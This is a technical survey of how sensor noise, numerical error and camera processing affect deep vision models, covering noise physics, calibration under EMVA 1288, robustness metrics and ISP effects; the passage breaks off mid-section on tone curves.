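# Robustness of deep vision systems to sensor noise, numerical error and intrinsic noise

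## What counts as noise in a vision system, and what robustness to it means

A deep vision system uses one or more neural networks in sequence to turn an image into an output such as a label ("water bottle"), a set of boxes around objects, or a cleaned-up copy of the image. Its input consists of numbers that a sensor measured and software then processed, and those numbers vary partly for reasons unrelated to the scene. Noise is variation in a measurement or computation that carries no information about the scene and was not designed to mislead the model. Robustness to noise is, loosely, how little noise degrades the model's output.

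In practice, the trouble comes from a mismatch between training and deployment. Developers train vision models mostly on well-exposed photographs that a camera has already processed. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) checked the camera settings stored with images in 13 common datasets and found that 50–80% of the images were taken with the camera on automatic. Developers then deploy the model with a different sensor, in a dim corridor, or on a phone whose software decodes image files slightly differently from the training machine. These differences can change the model's answers even when nothing is broken and nobody is attacking the system.

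### From scene to label

In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) took two photographs of a water bottle with a Samsung Galaxy S10, about a second apart and without touching the phone. The photographs looked the same, but MobileNetV2, a small image classifier designed for phones, labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble".

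Photons reach the camera at random moments, so two equal exposures of the same bottle collect slightly different numbers of them (shot noise). The sensor converts photons to electrons, electrons to a voltage, and the voltage to a digital number. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising* (2020) follows this sequence to build its noise model. The electronics add error (read noise), and rounding the voltage to a digital number adds more. The result is a raw image, whose values are roughly proportional to the light received.

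Classifiers almost never receive raw images. The camera's image signal processor first fills in the colours that each pixel did not measure, corrects colour and lens distortion, and suppresses some of the noise. The phone then compresses the result. Of the phones Cidon and colleagues tested, the Samsung used JPEG and the iPhone used HEIF. The output is an sRGB image, the ordinary picture file. These steps change both the size and the pattern of the noise that was present at the sensor.

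More error enters when software prepares the file for the network. It decodes the JPEG into an array of red, green and blue values, shrinks the array to the size the network accepts, and sometimes converts between colour formats. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, documents that three widely used libraries, OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, decode the same file into different pixel values, partly because some of them compute the same mathematical transform with a faster, less precise method.

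The network then performs many millions of multiplications and additions, rounding each result. It usually uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, though some hardware allows only 16-bit numbers or 8-bit integers. A digital processor normally gets the same result when it repeats a calculation, but an analog accelerator, which represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltages or conductances, does not. If the network is a detector, software then converts its output into box coordinates and rounds those too.

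The phone, software and network were the same for both shots, so the change from bottle to bubble probably began with the light or the sensor. Cidon and colleagues attribute it to random noise during image capture. A phone on automatic settings can also process two consecutive shots slightly differently, and the demonstration does not rule that out.

### Sensor error, numerical error, intrinsic noise

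Sensor error is the difference between a pixel's digital value and the value that the average light falling on it should have produced. It includes random variation in the number of photons, error added by the electronics, and any fixed error specific to that pixel.

Numerical error is the difference between the exact result of a computation and the result obtained with finite precision or a different implementation. Unlike most noise, it is usually repeatable. The same file processed by the same library on the same chip gives the same numbers. It behaves like noise only for someone who does not know which library or chip the model will run on. *SysNoise* treats it as random largely for this reason, since training a separate model for each target device is impractical, and reports classification accuracy drops of up to 9.97% from mismatches between training and deployment systems. The effect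 can be much smaller. When Cidon and colleagues ran one model on identical files on five phones, predictions disagreed on only 0.64% of images. The cause appeared to be JPEG decoding, and the disagreement vanished with PNG files, which are lossless.

Intrinsic noise is randomness in the physical process itself, not the result of a fault or a bad setting. Authors use the term for two different things. *Seeing into Darkness* (2016), on recognizing objects from very few photons, describes noise sources "intrinsic to the camera", and its model of them includes the random arrival of light. *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization* (2020) uses the term for noise from the physical components of an analog computing device. Both uses are reasonable, but a claim about one kind of noise does not apply to the other.

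The remedy for noise depends on its source. Cooling a sensor or improving its electronics reduces thermal and readout noise, but with ordinary light sources no sensor can get below the photon randomness, as *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) explains. Later digital processing cannot recover task-relevant information lost at detection. *Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) simulated pictures of clothing with only ideal shot noise, and at ten detected photons per picture there was hardly any visible structure left. An engineer can avoid the noise of an analog computing device by using a digital chip, but the chip will be slower and use more energy.

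### Blur, exposure, weather and labels

Robustness studies often group noise with other kinds of image damage. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 types of artificial damage in four families: noise, blur, weather and "digital" effects such as compression. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, instead classify damage by its origin, and their "sensor" class includes Gaussian noise, motion blur and lens distortion.

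This grouping is fine for organizing tests, but the mechanisms have little in common. Blur spreads the light from one point of the scene over neighbouring pixels, and it need not be random. Wrong exposure means the sensor collected too much or too little light. A picture underexposed by one stop received half the light it should have, which makes its noise more noticeable, but the darkness itself comes from a setting. Fog and snow are part of the scene.

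"Label noise" refers to errors in the training labels rather than in the images. ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, separates cups from mugs and laptops from notebooks so inconsistently that Kotseruba and Tsotsos accepted either label when they scored their models.

A rough test for noise is to photograph a still scene twice without changing anything and subtract one picture from the other. Random noise remains in the difference, while steady blur and bad exposure cancel. Sensor errors that repeat in every frame also cancel, even though they can harm a vision system too.

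### Bias, correlation and signal-to-noise ratio

Bias is the part of an error that stays the same when a measurement is repeated, and variance measures the part that changes. If a pixel should collect 10,000 electrons on average but responds 1% too strongly, its readings average about 10,100, a bias of 100. Shot noise moves each reading by roughly another 100 up or down. Averaging a hundred frames shrinks the random part to about 10 but leaves the bias at 100. A 1% error is realistic, since *High-level numerical simulations of noise in CCD and CMOS photosensors* (2014) gives 0.01 to 0.02 as the typical factor for differences in response between pixels.

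Random noise can also turn into bias. A recorded value cannot go below zero, so a nearly black pixel loses the negative half of its fluctuations. In a burst of photographs described in *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, a textbook chapter on computational photography, one such pixel read zero in about 44% of the frames, and its average was too bright. The distinction between random noise and bias also matters for computing hardware. *Beyond Noise* (2026), an experimental study of an analog accelerator at different temperatures, traced the loss of accuracy mainly to systematic errors and found that random noise alone could not explain it.

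Errors are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about another, and correlated if they tend to vary together. Independent errors partly cancel because their variances add, so two sources with standard deviations of 3 and 4 combine to give 5, not 7. Correlated errors need not cancel. If each of 100 pixels in a row has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, their average is off by about 1. If the whole row shares an offset of 10, the average is off by 10.

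Shared offsets of this kind occur because sensors read out their pixels row by row. *Estimating Fine-Grained Noise Model via Contrastive Learning* (2022) lists row noise as one of the four most significant noise components in real images, along with shot noise, readout noise and a colour bias. In computing hardware, *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (2021) classifies the effect of temperature and voltage variation in an analog circuit as correlated noise. A convolutional network computes weighted sums over neighbouring pixels, so both the pattern and the amount of noise affect its output.

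The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the mean signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise. With shot noise alone, a pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a standard deviation of 100 and an SNR of 100, while a pixel that collects 100 photons has a standard deviation of 10 and an SNR of 10. The darker pixel has less noise in absolute terms, but its measurement is worse because the noise is larger relative to the signal.

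### Average-case and worst-case robustness

This literature uses the word "robustness" loosely. Drenkow and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of robustness to natural image damage and found that formal definitions were largely absent. Two notions of robustness need to be distinguished.

Average-case robustness is the probability that the prediction stays correct when noise is drawn from a stated distribution. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, a classifier $f$ and noise $\varepsilon$ from a distribution $R$, it is

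$$P_{\varepsilon \sim R}\,[\,f(x+\varepsilon)=y\,].$$

A prediction is worst-case robust if no perturbation $\delta$ within a size limit, $\lVert\delta\rVert \le b$, changes it. An adversarial perturbation is one that someone has selected because it changes the prediction.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, show that a yes-or-no worst-case test omits how often a classifier fails. An image classified correctly at 99% of the points within the perturbation limit fails the test, and so does an image classified correctly at only 1%. Random noise would rarely cause an error on the first image but would usually cause one on the second. Average-case robustness is the natural notion for this subject because no adversary chooses shot noise. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) found classifiers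 orders of magnitude more robust to typical random noise than to worst-case perturbations.

For a linear classifier with two classes the average-case probability has a simple formula. Let $c$ be the margin, the amount by which the score clears the decision point, let $u$ be the vector of weights, and let each pixel carry independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise then shifts the score by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma\lVert u\rVert$, and a correct prediction survives with probability

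$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{c}{\sigma\lVert u\rVert}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of two standard deviations gives 97.7%. Double the noise and it falls to 84.1%.

Deep networks are not linear, and Han and colleagues approximate them by linear functions near each image, an approximation that worsens as the noise grows. The blunt alternative is to draw noisy copies of the image and count how many keep their label. For small networks on simple datasets they needed about 10,000 copies per image before the estimate settled. (They count agreement with the model's original prediction, which is the same thing as correctness only if the model was right to begin with.)

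The weakness of the average-case notion is that someone has to choose the distribution $R$. This choice can decide the result, so an average-case figure reported without its noise distribution is close to meaningless. Drenkow and colleagues object that common benchmark scores weight every type and severity of damage equally, although real conditions differ widely in how often they occur.

### How researchers score the damage

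For classification the usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's highest-scoring label is the right one.

Detectors need a more elaborate measure because they return any number of boxes, each with a confidence score. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. As the confidence threshold drops, recall (the share of real objects found) rises, and precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, commonly averaged over classes. It combines errors in class with errors in location, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos chose a measure that separates them.

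Researchers who remove noise from images mostly report peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), as Yan (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, does for denoising networks. It compares the cleaned image with a reference, pixel by pixel:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\ \text{decibels},$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value and MSE the mean squared error. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, noise with a standard deviation of 25 gives about 20 decibels, and halving the error adds about 6. Nothing in the formula refers to what the picture shows, so a better PSNR does not guarantee a better label.

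Finally, robustness can be measured by the share of predictions that flip between near-identical inputs. Hendrycks and Dietterich compute this as a flip probability. For noise, they compare the prediction on each slightly noisy copy with the prediction on the clean image and report the fraction that differ. This calculation doesn't use the true label, so a model that makes the same wrong prediction every time gets a perfect score.

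The "instability" measure of Cidon and colleagues does use the true label, counting a photograph as unstable if at least one phone's version gets a correct label and at least one gets a clearly wrong one. Accuracy was similar across their five phones, between 59% and 64%, yet 14–17% of images were unstable, which the accuracy figures alone would not have revealed. The percentage depends on the number of phones, though, because adding a phone can raise it but never lower it.

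Kotseruba and Tsotsos group photographs of the same scene that have the same exposure but different camera settings, and report the share of groups in which the standard deviation of the model's score exceeds its mean. This threshold is lenient when answers are scored as right or wrong, because a group exceeds it only if the model gets fewer than about half of the images right. A classifier that fails on a third of the near-identical photographs in each group would count as stable.

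## How a camera sensor adds noise to light

Noise enters a raw image at every step from photon to electron, from electron to voltage and from voltage to digital number. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography*, write the raw value $D$ of a pixel as

$$D = KI + N,$$

where $I$ is the number of electrons the light frees on average, $K$ is the system gain in digital units per electron, and $N$ is the sum of all the noise. With a gain of 0.1, 10,000 electrons become 1,000 digital units. A higher ISO setting raises $K$ but lets in no extra light. The model describes CMOS sensors, the dominant type today.

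### From photons to electrons

A pixel converts only a fraction of the photons that reach it, its quantum efficiency, into electrons. If 2,000 photons hit a pixel with a quantum efficiency of 0.5, it collects 1,000 electrons on average. Since photons arrive independently of one another, the count $n$ in any one exposure follows a Poisson distribution,

$$P(n)=\frac{I^{n}e^{-I}}{n!},$$

whose variance equals its mean $I$. This variation is shot noise. Losing photons at random leaves the distribution Poisson with a smaller mean, so an inefficient pixel has the same shot noise as a perfect one in dimmer light.

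A Poisson distribution is almost indistinguishable from a Gaussian at high counts but lopsided at low ones. A pixel that collects 2 electrons on average collects none in about 14% of exposures. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put nearly 8% of the counts below zero, which is impossible.

Heat also frees electrons in the pixel, and these are indistinguishable from the electrons freed by light. They form the dark current. Their number also follows a Poisson distribution, with a mean proportional to the exposure time. A dark current of 5 electrons per second adds an average of 50 electrons to a ten-second exposure, with a standard deviation of about 7. A camera can subtract the average but not the random variation around it, so dark current can still be detected after this correction from the variance, which rises with exposure time.

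Dark current rises steeply with temperature. The European Machine Vision Association's camera measurement standard, EMVA 1288, used to describe this rise with a formula in which dark current doubles each time the temperature increases by a fixed amount. The current release omits the formula because many modern CMOS sensors no longer follow it (EMVA, 2021).

Pixels also differ in how strongly they respond to the same light. EMVA puts the typical spatial variation at 0.3–1.0% of the signal, below the 1–2% in the simulation study cited earlier. This error is proportional to the signal, whereas shot noise grows only with the square root of the signal, so response differences matter most in bright areas. Wei and colleagues leave these differences out of their low-light model because recent cameras have become more uniform. That is reasonable at 100 electrons, where a 1% difference is 1 electron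 and the shot noise is 10.

EMVA objects to the common name "fixed-pattern noise" for differences between pixels because these differences do not change over time. But a vision model that receives a single picture cannot separate the fixed error from the changing error, because the picture contains only their sum.

### From electrons to voltage

At the end of the exposure, the sensor converts each pixel's charge to a voltage, amplifies it and reads it out. The circuits that do this produce thermal noise, and the transistor that passes on the pixel's voltage (the source follower) adds its own noise. Together these make up most of the read noise. Wei and colleagues also count dark-current fluctuation as read noise to keep the model compact.

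In real sensors, extreme read noise errors are more frequent than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Read noise is usually assumed to be Gaussian because a sum of many small independent errors should be. EMVA makes this assumption and describes the whole readout chain by a single variance. Wei and colleagues offer two explanations for the heavy tails. One is that defects in the silicon can trap a charge carrier and release it later, and a single trap may shift a pixel's reading by a large step. The other is that dark current occasionally spikes.

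Row noise is an offset that all pixels in a row share. It appears as faint horizontal stripes when someone brightens a very dark picture. Wei and colleagues model it as one Gaussian offset per row. They ignore vertical stripes because these were negligible in their cameras. EMVA has testers measure row and column patterns separately, since a modern sensor may have either.

A few pixels are defective. A "hot" pixel has so much dark current that it looks bright in an otherwise black picture, while other defective pixels respond too weakly or not at all. EMVA sets no threshold for calling a pixel defective because tolerance varies by application. Instead, it asks for histograms with a logarithmic vertical axis, where a Gaussian appears as a downward parabola and even one stray pixel among millions stands out beside it. EMVA also notes that people usually cope well with a few defective pixels,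 but some algorithms do not.

### From voltage to digital number

The converter at the end of the chain rounds the voltage to the nearest of a limited set of levels. If the levels are a step $q$ apart, the rounding error $e$ lies anywhere between $-q/2$ and $q/2$ with equal probability, and its variance is

$$\frac{1}{q}\int_{-q/2}^{q/2} e^{2}\,de=\frac{q^{2}}{12}.$$

Rounding to steps of one digital unit adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 units. At a gain of $K=1$ this is 0.29 electrons, which has little effect. At $K=0.1$ one step spans ten electrons, and the rounding variance is 8.3 electrons squared, almost as much as the 9 electrons squared from a read noise of 3 electrons.

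The rounding error is approximately uniform only if the noise before rounding is large enough to spread readings over several levels. With very little noise, every reading of a constant signal rounds to the same number, and the error becomes a constant bias. EMVA therefore considers a dark variance below 0.24 squared units too small for a reliable estimate of the underlying noise.

Cameras also add a constant, the black level, to every reading so that noise in dark areas can lower a reading without it reaching zero. Software later subtracts this constant. If it subtracts the wrong value, every pixel is off by the difference, which is called a black-level error.

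### The photon-transfer relation

Nobody can count the electrons in a pixel directly, but the noise reveals how many there are. Separate the shot noise $N_p$ from everything that does not depend on light, $N_o$:

$$D = K(I+N_p)+N_o.$$

The two parts are independent, so their variances add, and multiplying a quantity by $K$ multiplies its variance by $K^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=K^{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(I+N_p)+\mathrm{Var}(N_o).$$

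Since $I+N_p$ is a Poisson count, its variance is $I$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=K^{2}I+\mathrm{Var}(N_o)=K\cdot(KI)+\mathrm{Var}(N_o).$$

The term $KI$ is the mean signal in digital units, with the dark level subtracted. A plot of variance against this mean is therefore a straight line whose slope is the gain and whose intercept is the variance of the light-independent noise.

EMVA illustrates its methods with a simulated camera that has a gain of 0.1 and a dark noise of 30 electrons. By the formula, this camera's variance is about 109 squared digital units at a mean of 1,000 and about 209 at a mean of 2,000. The slope is 100/1,000, or 0.1, which matches the gain. Extending the line to zero light gives a variance of about 9.1, of which 0.08 comes from rounding. The square root of the remaining 9 is 3 digital units, and dividing that by the gain gives the dark noise of 30 electrons.

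The derivation requires read noise to have a finite variance, but not to be Gaussian, so the line stays straight even when the noise has heavy tails. The line bends near saturation, where clipping cuts off the upward fluctuations. Computing the variance across the pixels of a single frame also bends it, because differences in response between pixels add a term that grows with the square of the signal.

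The Poisson-Gaussian model is this line turned into a recipe for noise. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RPG-VST*, a method for denoising raw images, write it for each colour plane as zero-mean noise with variance

$$\sigma^2(x)=a\,x+b,$$

where $x$ is the clean signal, $a$ sets the shot noise and $b$ the read noise. Like many others they replace the Poisson part with a Gaussian of the same variance. Two numbers per colour are convenient, but they contain no information about heavy tails, row offsets or a wrong black level. Wei and colleagues blame these omissions, together with the Gaussian shortcut at low counts, for the model's poor results as a source of training data in extreme low light.

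### Calibrating a camera

To obtain the numbers for a particular camera, Wei and colleagues take two kinds of picture at each ISO setting. For flat-field frames, they photograph a white sheet of paper on an evenly lit wall, close up with the lens focused at infinity so the paper's texture doesn't show. For dark frames, which they call bias frames, they leave the lens cap on in a dark room and use the shortest possible exposure.

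The gain $K$ comes from flat-field frames. The median of each frame estimates the true signal, and $K$ is the slope of a straight line fitted to variance against signal. The measured points lay almost exactly on the line.

The remaining noise components are estimated from dark frames in a fixed order, because each step removes a component that would distort the next estimate. The colour offset is the difference between each colour channel's average and the black level recorded in the file. Subtracting this offset and averaging each row then gives the row offsets. In a row of 4,000 pixels with an independent read noise of 3 units, the average is uncertain by only about 0.05 units, so almost any larger difference between row averages must come from an offset shared by the whole row. A statistical test did not reject a Gaussian distribution for the row offsets, but this does not show that they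 are Gaussian.

Once the row offsets are gone too, the read noise of individual pixels remains. *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, the conference version of this work, shows the fit for a Sony A7S2 and a Nikon D850. Most readings followed a Gaussian, but the extremes did not, so Wei and colleagues turned to the Tukey lambda family. Its members are defined by the value below which a fraction $p$ of the readings falls:

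$$Q(p)=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{p^{\lambda}-(1-p)^{\lambda}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the centre, $\sigma$ the scale and $\lambda$ the shape. At $\lambda=0.14$ the curve is nearly Gaussian, and smaller values make the tails heavier. At $\lambda=0.14$, the reading that one pixel in 10,000 exceeds is 5.3 times as far from the centre as the reading that one pixel in four exceeds. At $\lambda=-0.1$, a value chosen here for illustration, it is 12.7 times as far. A 12-megapixel frame has about 1,200 pixels beyond the one-in-10,000 reading on the bright side alone.

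The fit plots the sorted readings against the theoretical ones for many values of $\lambda$ and keeps the value that gives the straightest plot. In one case the coefficient of determination $R^2$, which would be 1 for a perfect line, was 0.972 for the Tukey lambda distribution and 0.886 for the Gaussian. The Tukey family was certain to fit somewhat better, since it has an extra adjustable parameter and includes a near-Gaussian as a special case. The gap is still large, because Gaussian data with this many pixels would give an $R^2$ very close to 1 on a Gaussian probability plot.

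Wei and colleagues also found heavy tails in the noise of the dark frames, which are taken without any light, so the tails come from the readout. An earlier model had reproduced them by mixing two Poisson distributions, which makes the tails depend on the amount of light.

The parameters, including the shape $\lambda$, differed widely between cameras, so even the form of the distribution changes from one camera to another. For a given camera, they are stable at a fixed ISO. Across ISO settings, the scales of the read noise and the row noise rise with the gain, roughly along a straight line on logarithmic axes, while $\lambda$ and the colour offset show no clear relation to the gain. A calibrated noise model therefore describes only one camera, and modelling another requires new measurements.

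The procedure's dark frames are exposed too briefly to measure the dark current that builds up during the long exposures that night photographs often need.

### What EMVA 1288 prescribes

The industry's own procedure is EMVA 1288. Release 4.0 replaced Release 3.1, from 2016, on 21 June 2021 and is still the newest release on EMVA's *Downloads* page. It has two documents, one of which, "Linear", applies to cameras whose raw output is proportional to the light. "Linear" doesn't apply to cameras that interpolate colour, denoise or sharpen internally, because these steps make the noise in neighbouring pixels dependent.

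EMVA issued the companion document "General", which does not use the photon-transfer line, for cameras that respond nonlinearly or provide no raw data. *Performance Characterization of Modern Image Sensors and Cameras*, a conference paper from Heidelberg University, attributes the addition to the growing number of cameras that the simple linear model does not fit.

Under the linear procedure, a tester removes the lens and lights the sensor evenly with a narrow band of wavelengths. The light source sits eight times its own diameter from the sensor. The tester then takes two images at each of at least 50 exposure levels, from darkness to saturation, plus two dark images at every exposure time used.

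As in the still-scene test described earlier, the tester subtracts one image of a pair from the other to isolate the random noise. The variance of that noise in one image is half the variance of the difference. Two images are enough because each contains so many pixels. For a one-megapixel sensor, the uncertainty in the variance is only about 0.14%. The tester fits the photon-transfer line up to 70% of saturation. A calibrated photodiode at the sensor's position measures the incoming light, which is used to calculate the quantum efficiency. The photodiode is accurate to 3–5%, which limits the accuracy of the quantum efficiency.

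To measure differences between pixels, the tester typically averages 100 to 500 frames, both in darkness and at half saturation, until the random noise nearly vanishes and the fixed pattern remains. A filter removes gradual changes across the sensor beforehand, so the published figures exclude them.

The resulting data sheet has two limits. The manufacturer certifies its own compliance and needs to measure only one camera. The standard also calls for measurements at the lowest usable gain, with a separate set for any other setting. A sheet that covers only the lowest gain is a poor guide to how the same camera performs at high ISO on a dark street.

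When the camera is not available, the variance line can be fitted to flat patches in a single raw photograph. Wang and colleagues do this with tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. Leftover texture raises a tile's variance, clipping lowers it, and one defective pixel can make it unusable. In a sample crop, tiles with a variance more than three standard deviations above the fitted line were about 29 times as common as a Gaussian would predict. In an ordinary least-squares fit, such tiles pull the line away from the rest. These heavy tails are in the errors of the fit and are distinct from the heavy tails of read noise.

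Wang and colleagues reduce the influence of outlying tiles, which usually helps. But in very dark pictures, where read noise dominates everywhere, the fit can still count read noise as noise from the light, because there are hardly any bright tiles to determine the slope of the line.

### Which noise dominates at which light level

For a pixel that collects $n$ electrons on average and has a read noise of $\sigma_r$ electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is

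$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{n+\sigma_r^{2}}},$$

leaving rounding aside. The gain has cancelled, because it multiplies signal and noise alike. Pictures at high ISO look noisy mainly because photographers use high ISO when there is little light.

The table shows the formula's results for a read noise of 3 electrons. The last column also accounts for response differences of 1%, using the "total SNR" that EMVA defines for this purpose.

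| Electrons collected | Shot-noise variance | Read-noise variance | SNR | SNR with 1% response differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 9 | 9.6 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9 | 100 | 71 |

At 10 electrons, shot noise from the light and read noise from the electronics contribute almost equally, and read noise is larger only below 9 electrons. At 100 electrons, shot noise makes up 92% of the variance. At 10,000 electrons, eliminating read noise would make no practical difference, but the differences between pixels are as large as the shot noise. If those differences are 1%, the total SNR cannot exceed 100, however much light there is.

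Wei and colleagues put a conventional photograph at roughly 1,000 photons per pixel, moonlight at about 10 and starlight at about 1. Better electronics therefore help mainly at night. A sensor with a read noise of 30 electrons would reach an SNR of only 0.3 at 10 electrons and 3.2 at 100, but 96 at 10,000. Doubling the light nearly doubles the SNR in dim light, where read noise dominates, but in bright light, where shot noise dominates, doubling the SNR takes four times the light.

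The SNR depends on the noise only through its standard deviation, so two sensors with the same SNR can still differ in how many pixels have very large errors.

### Black-level error and colour casts

In very low light, the average of the noise is not zero, and the colour offset is the only model so far that allows for this. When Wei and colleagues averaged each colour channel of their dark frames, the results were far from the black level recorded in the file. Chance cannot explain this, because averaging three million pixels with an independent noise of 10 units leaves an uncertainty of about 0.006 units. The offsets also differed between the colours.

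They attribute the offset to leftover dark current, which is hard to reconcile with their own measurement because few thermal electrons can gather in the shortest possible exposure. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as an error in the recorded black level. The true black level depends mostly on the ISO setting but also drifts with exposure time and sensor temperature, and the value in the file does not reflect this drift. A dark frame cannot separate these explanations, because both shift its average in the same way.

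An equal offset in all channels can produce a colour cast. Suppose a dim grey surface should give raw values of 2 in red, 4 in green and 2 in blue, and the camera doubles red and blue to make the surface look neutral. If the black level is off by 0.5, the raw values become 2.5, 4.5 and 2.5, and doubling red and blue gives 5, 4.5 and 5. Green is now too weak, so the grey turns purplish, the tint that Mohammadi and colleagues describe in the dark parts of such pictures. In daylight, the values are a thousand times larger, so nobody would notice the same offset. Low-light software makes the cast visible because it multiplies the raw values by 100 to 200 to brighten the scene.

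Mohammadi and colleagues trained denoising networks on several noise models to find out which omission causes the cast. Adding row noise and rounding to the Poisson-Gaussian model improved the pictures but left unrealistic colours. Adding a random black-level error removed much of the cast. Some cast remained even with a noise model calibrated on the camera, and with one trained on matched pairs of noisy and clean pictures from the same sensor. The team got better colours by estimating the black-level error from the noisy picture and subtracting it before denoising.

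Most of this evidence comes from comparing denoised pictures, which depend on the networks as much as on the sensor. The dark frames of Wei and colleagues show the offset more directly. Together, these results are good evidence that a nonzero average is a real component of low-light noise, but its physical origin is less certain.

The error can also enter the supposedly clean images that researchers use as references. Mohammadi and colleagues found a colour bias in the reference images of SIDD, a widely used collection of smartphone photographs for denoising. They traced the bias to how SIDD's makers processed and merged several frames. A network trained on these images learns the wrong colours.

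### Other sensors

Other imaging devices have different noise because they measure different things. An event camera reports changes in brightness at individual pixels instead of full pictures. It typically produces false events, which arrive roughly as a Poisson process, and its pixels' trigger thresholds have an approximately Gaussian spread. A lidar times the return of laser pulses, so its distances have a roughly Gaussian error, and rain or dust can cause missing and false points. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera-Radar Datasets* (Morales and Habibi, 2025) simulates automotive radar with an assumed noise model: Gaussian errors in distance, angle and speed that are proportional to the inverse square root of the SNR (for radar, a ratio of powers), ghost points from reflections, and lost points from weak echoes. An X-ray scanner counts photons and has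 Poisson noise, which the logarithm in the reconstruction then distorts. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) usually displays the magnitude of a signal with two components, each with Gaussian noise, so the magnitude follows a Rician distribution. Because a magnitude cannot be negative, the noise makes the dark background too bright on average.

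## What camera processing and image preparation do to the noise

In a raw image, noise is nearly independent between neighbouring pixels, apart from row offsets, and its variance rises linearly with brightness. The camera's image signal processor (ISP) then rescales the noise, changes its distribution and spreads it across neighbouring pixels and colours, so neither property holds in the sRGB image that a vision model normally receives.

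Camera makers keep their processing confidential, so researchers study it with simulated pipelines. *A Digital Image Processing Pipeline for Modelling of Realistic Noise* (Bielova, Hänsch and colleagues, 2019) applies white balance, demosaicing, denoising, a tone curve and JPEG compression, in that order. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP-Driven Data Modeling* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated pipeline to make training data for programs that brighten dark photographs, and varies the settings of each step to cover more kinds of image degradation. Both pipelines add noise to the raw image before processing it, so the processing alters the noise as well. Noise added to a finished picture does not go through these steps.

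### White balance and colour correction

White balance multiplies the red and blue values by constants so that grey surfaces look grey. Multiplying by $g$ increases the variance by a factor of $g^2$ but, like the system gain, leaves the SNR unchanged. It also preserves the shape of the distribution and the independence of the pixels. But with gains of 2, red and blue are noisier than green at the same final brightness, with twice the variance if shot noise dominates and four times the variance if read noise does.

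A camera's colour filters do not match the red, green and blue of the sRGB standard, so the ISP also mixes the channels. It might compute the new red as 1.6 times red, minus 0.5 times green, minus 0.1 times blue. These weights sum to 1, so a grey surface keeps its value. But the noise grows, because each channel's variance is multiplied by the square of its weight and the results add even when the weight is negative. The variance rises by a factor of $1.6^2+0.5^2+0.1^2=2.82$, which makes the standard deviation 68% larger.

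Mixing also correlates the noise in the colour channels, since each new channel contains some of the noise from all three old ones. If the new green is 1.5 times the old green, minus 0.2 times the old red, minus 0.3 times the old blue, its noise has a correlation of about −0.4 with the noise in the new red. Bielova and colleagues left colour mixing out of their simulation.

### Demosaicing and denoising

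Each pixel of an ordinary sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter, and demosaicing fills in the two colours the pixel did not measure. The simplest method, bilinear interpolation, replaces a missing green value with the average of its four green neighbours. Averaging four independent errors halves their standard deviation, so noise in the green channel alternates between strong and weak from one pixel to the next. Each interpolated green value also includes the errors of the neighbours it averages, so its error has a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs.

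Bilinear interpolation keeps the colours separate but leaves coloured fringes along edges. Median-based interpolation, one of the alternatives Bielova and colleagues offer, smooths the differences between colours. This gives sharper edges but passes noise from one colour to another.

Denoising correlates pixels further. Song and Rodríguez Muñoz (2026), in *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)*, explain why with a filter that adds each value in a row to the one before it and divides the sum by $\sqrt{2}$. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the outputs also have variance 1. Neighbouring outputs share one input, so their correlation is 0.5, and outputs two or more places apart are uncorrelated. A camera's smoothing filter correlates pixels in the same way over a larger area, and its weights also lower the variance.

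Real denoisers rarely just average neighbouring pixels. A median filter removes isolated extreme values, which thins the heavy tails of read noise. A bilateral filter averages only pixels of similar brightness, so it removes less noise beside an edge than in a clear sky, and the remaining noise depends on the image content. The simulation by Bielova and colleagues separates brightness from colour before denoising and smooths the colour part more. The remaining noise is mostly in brightness, which red, green and blue share, so their errors become positively correlated.

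### The tone curve

The ISP then applies a tone curve $f$, which brightens dark areas and compresses bright ones. Let $x$ be a pixel's value before the curve, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small error. To first order,

$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+f'(x)\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term is the output without noise, so the error after the curve is $f'(x)\,\varepsilon$, and

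$$\sigma_{\text{out}}\approx |f'(x)|\,\sigma_{\text{in}}.$$

The output noise equals the input noise times the slope of the curve. A common approximation to the sRGB curve is $f(x)=x^{1/2.2}$, with slope

$$f'(x)=\frac{1}{2.2}\,x^{-0.545}.$$

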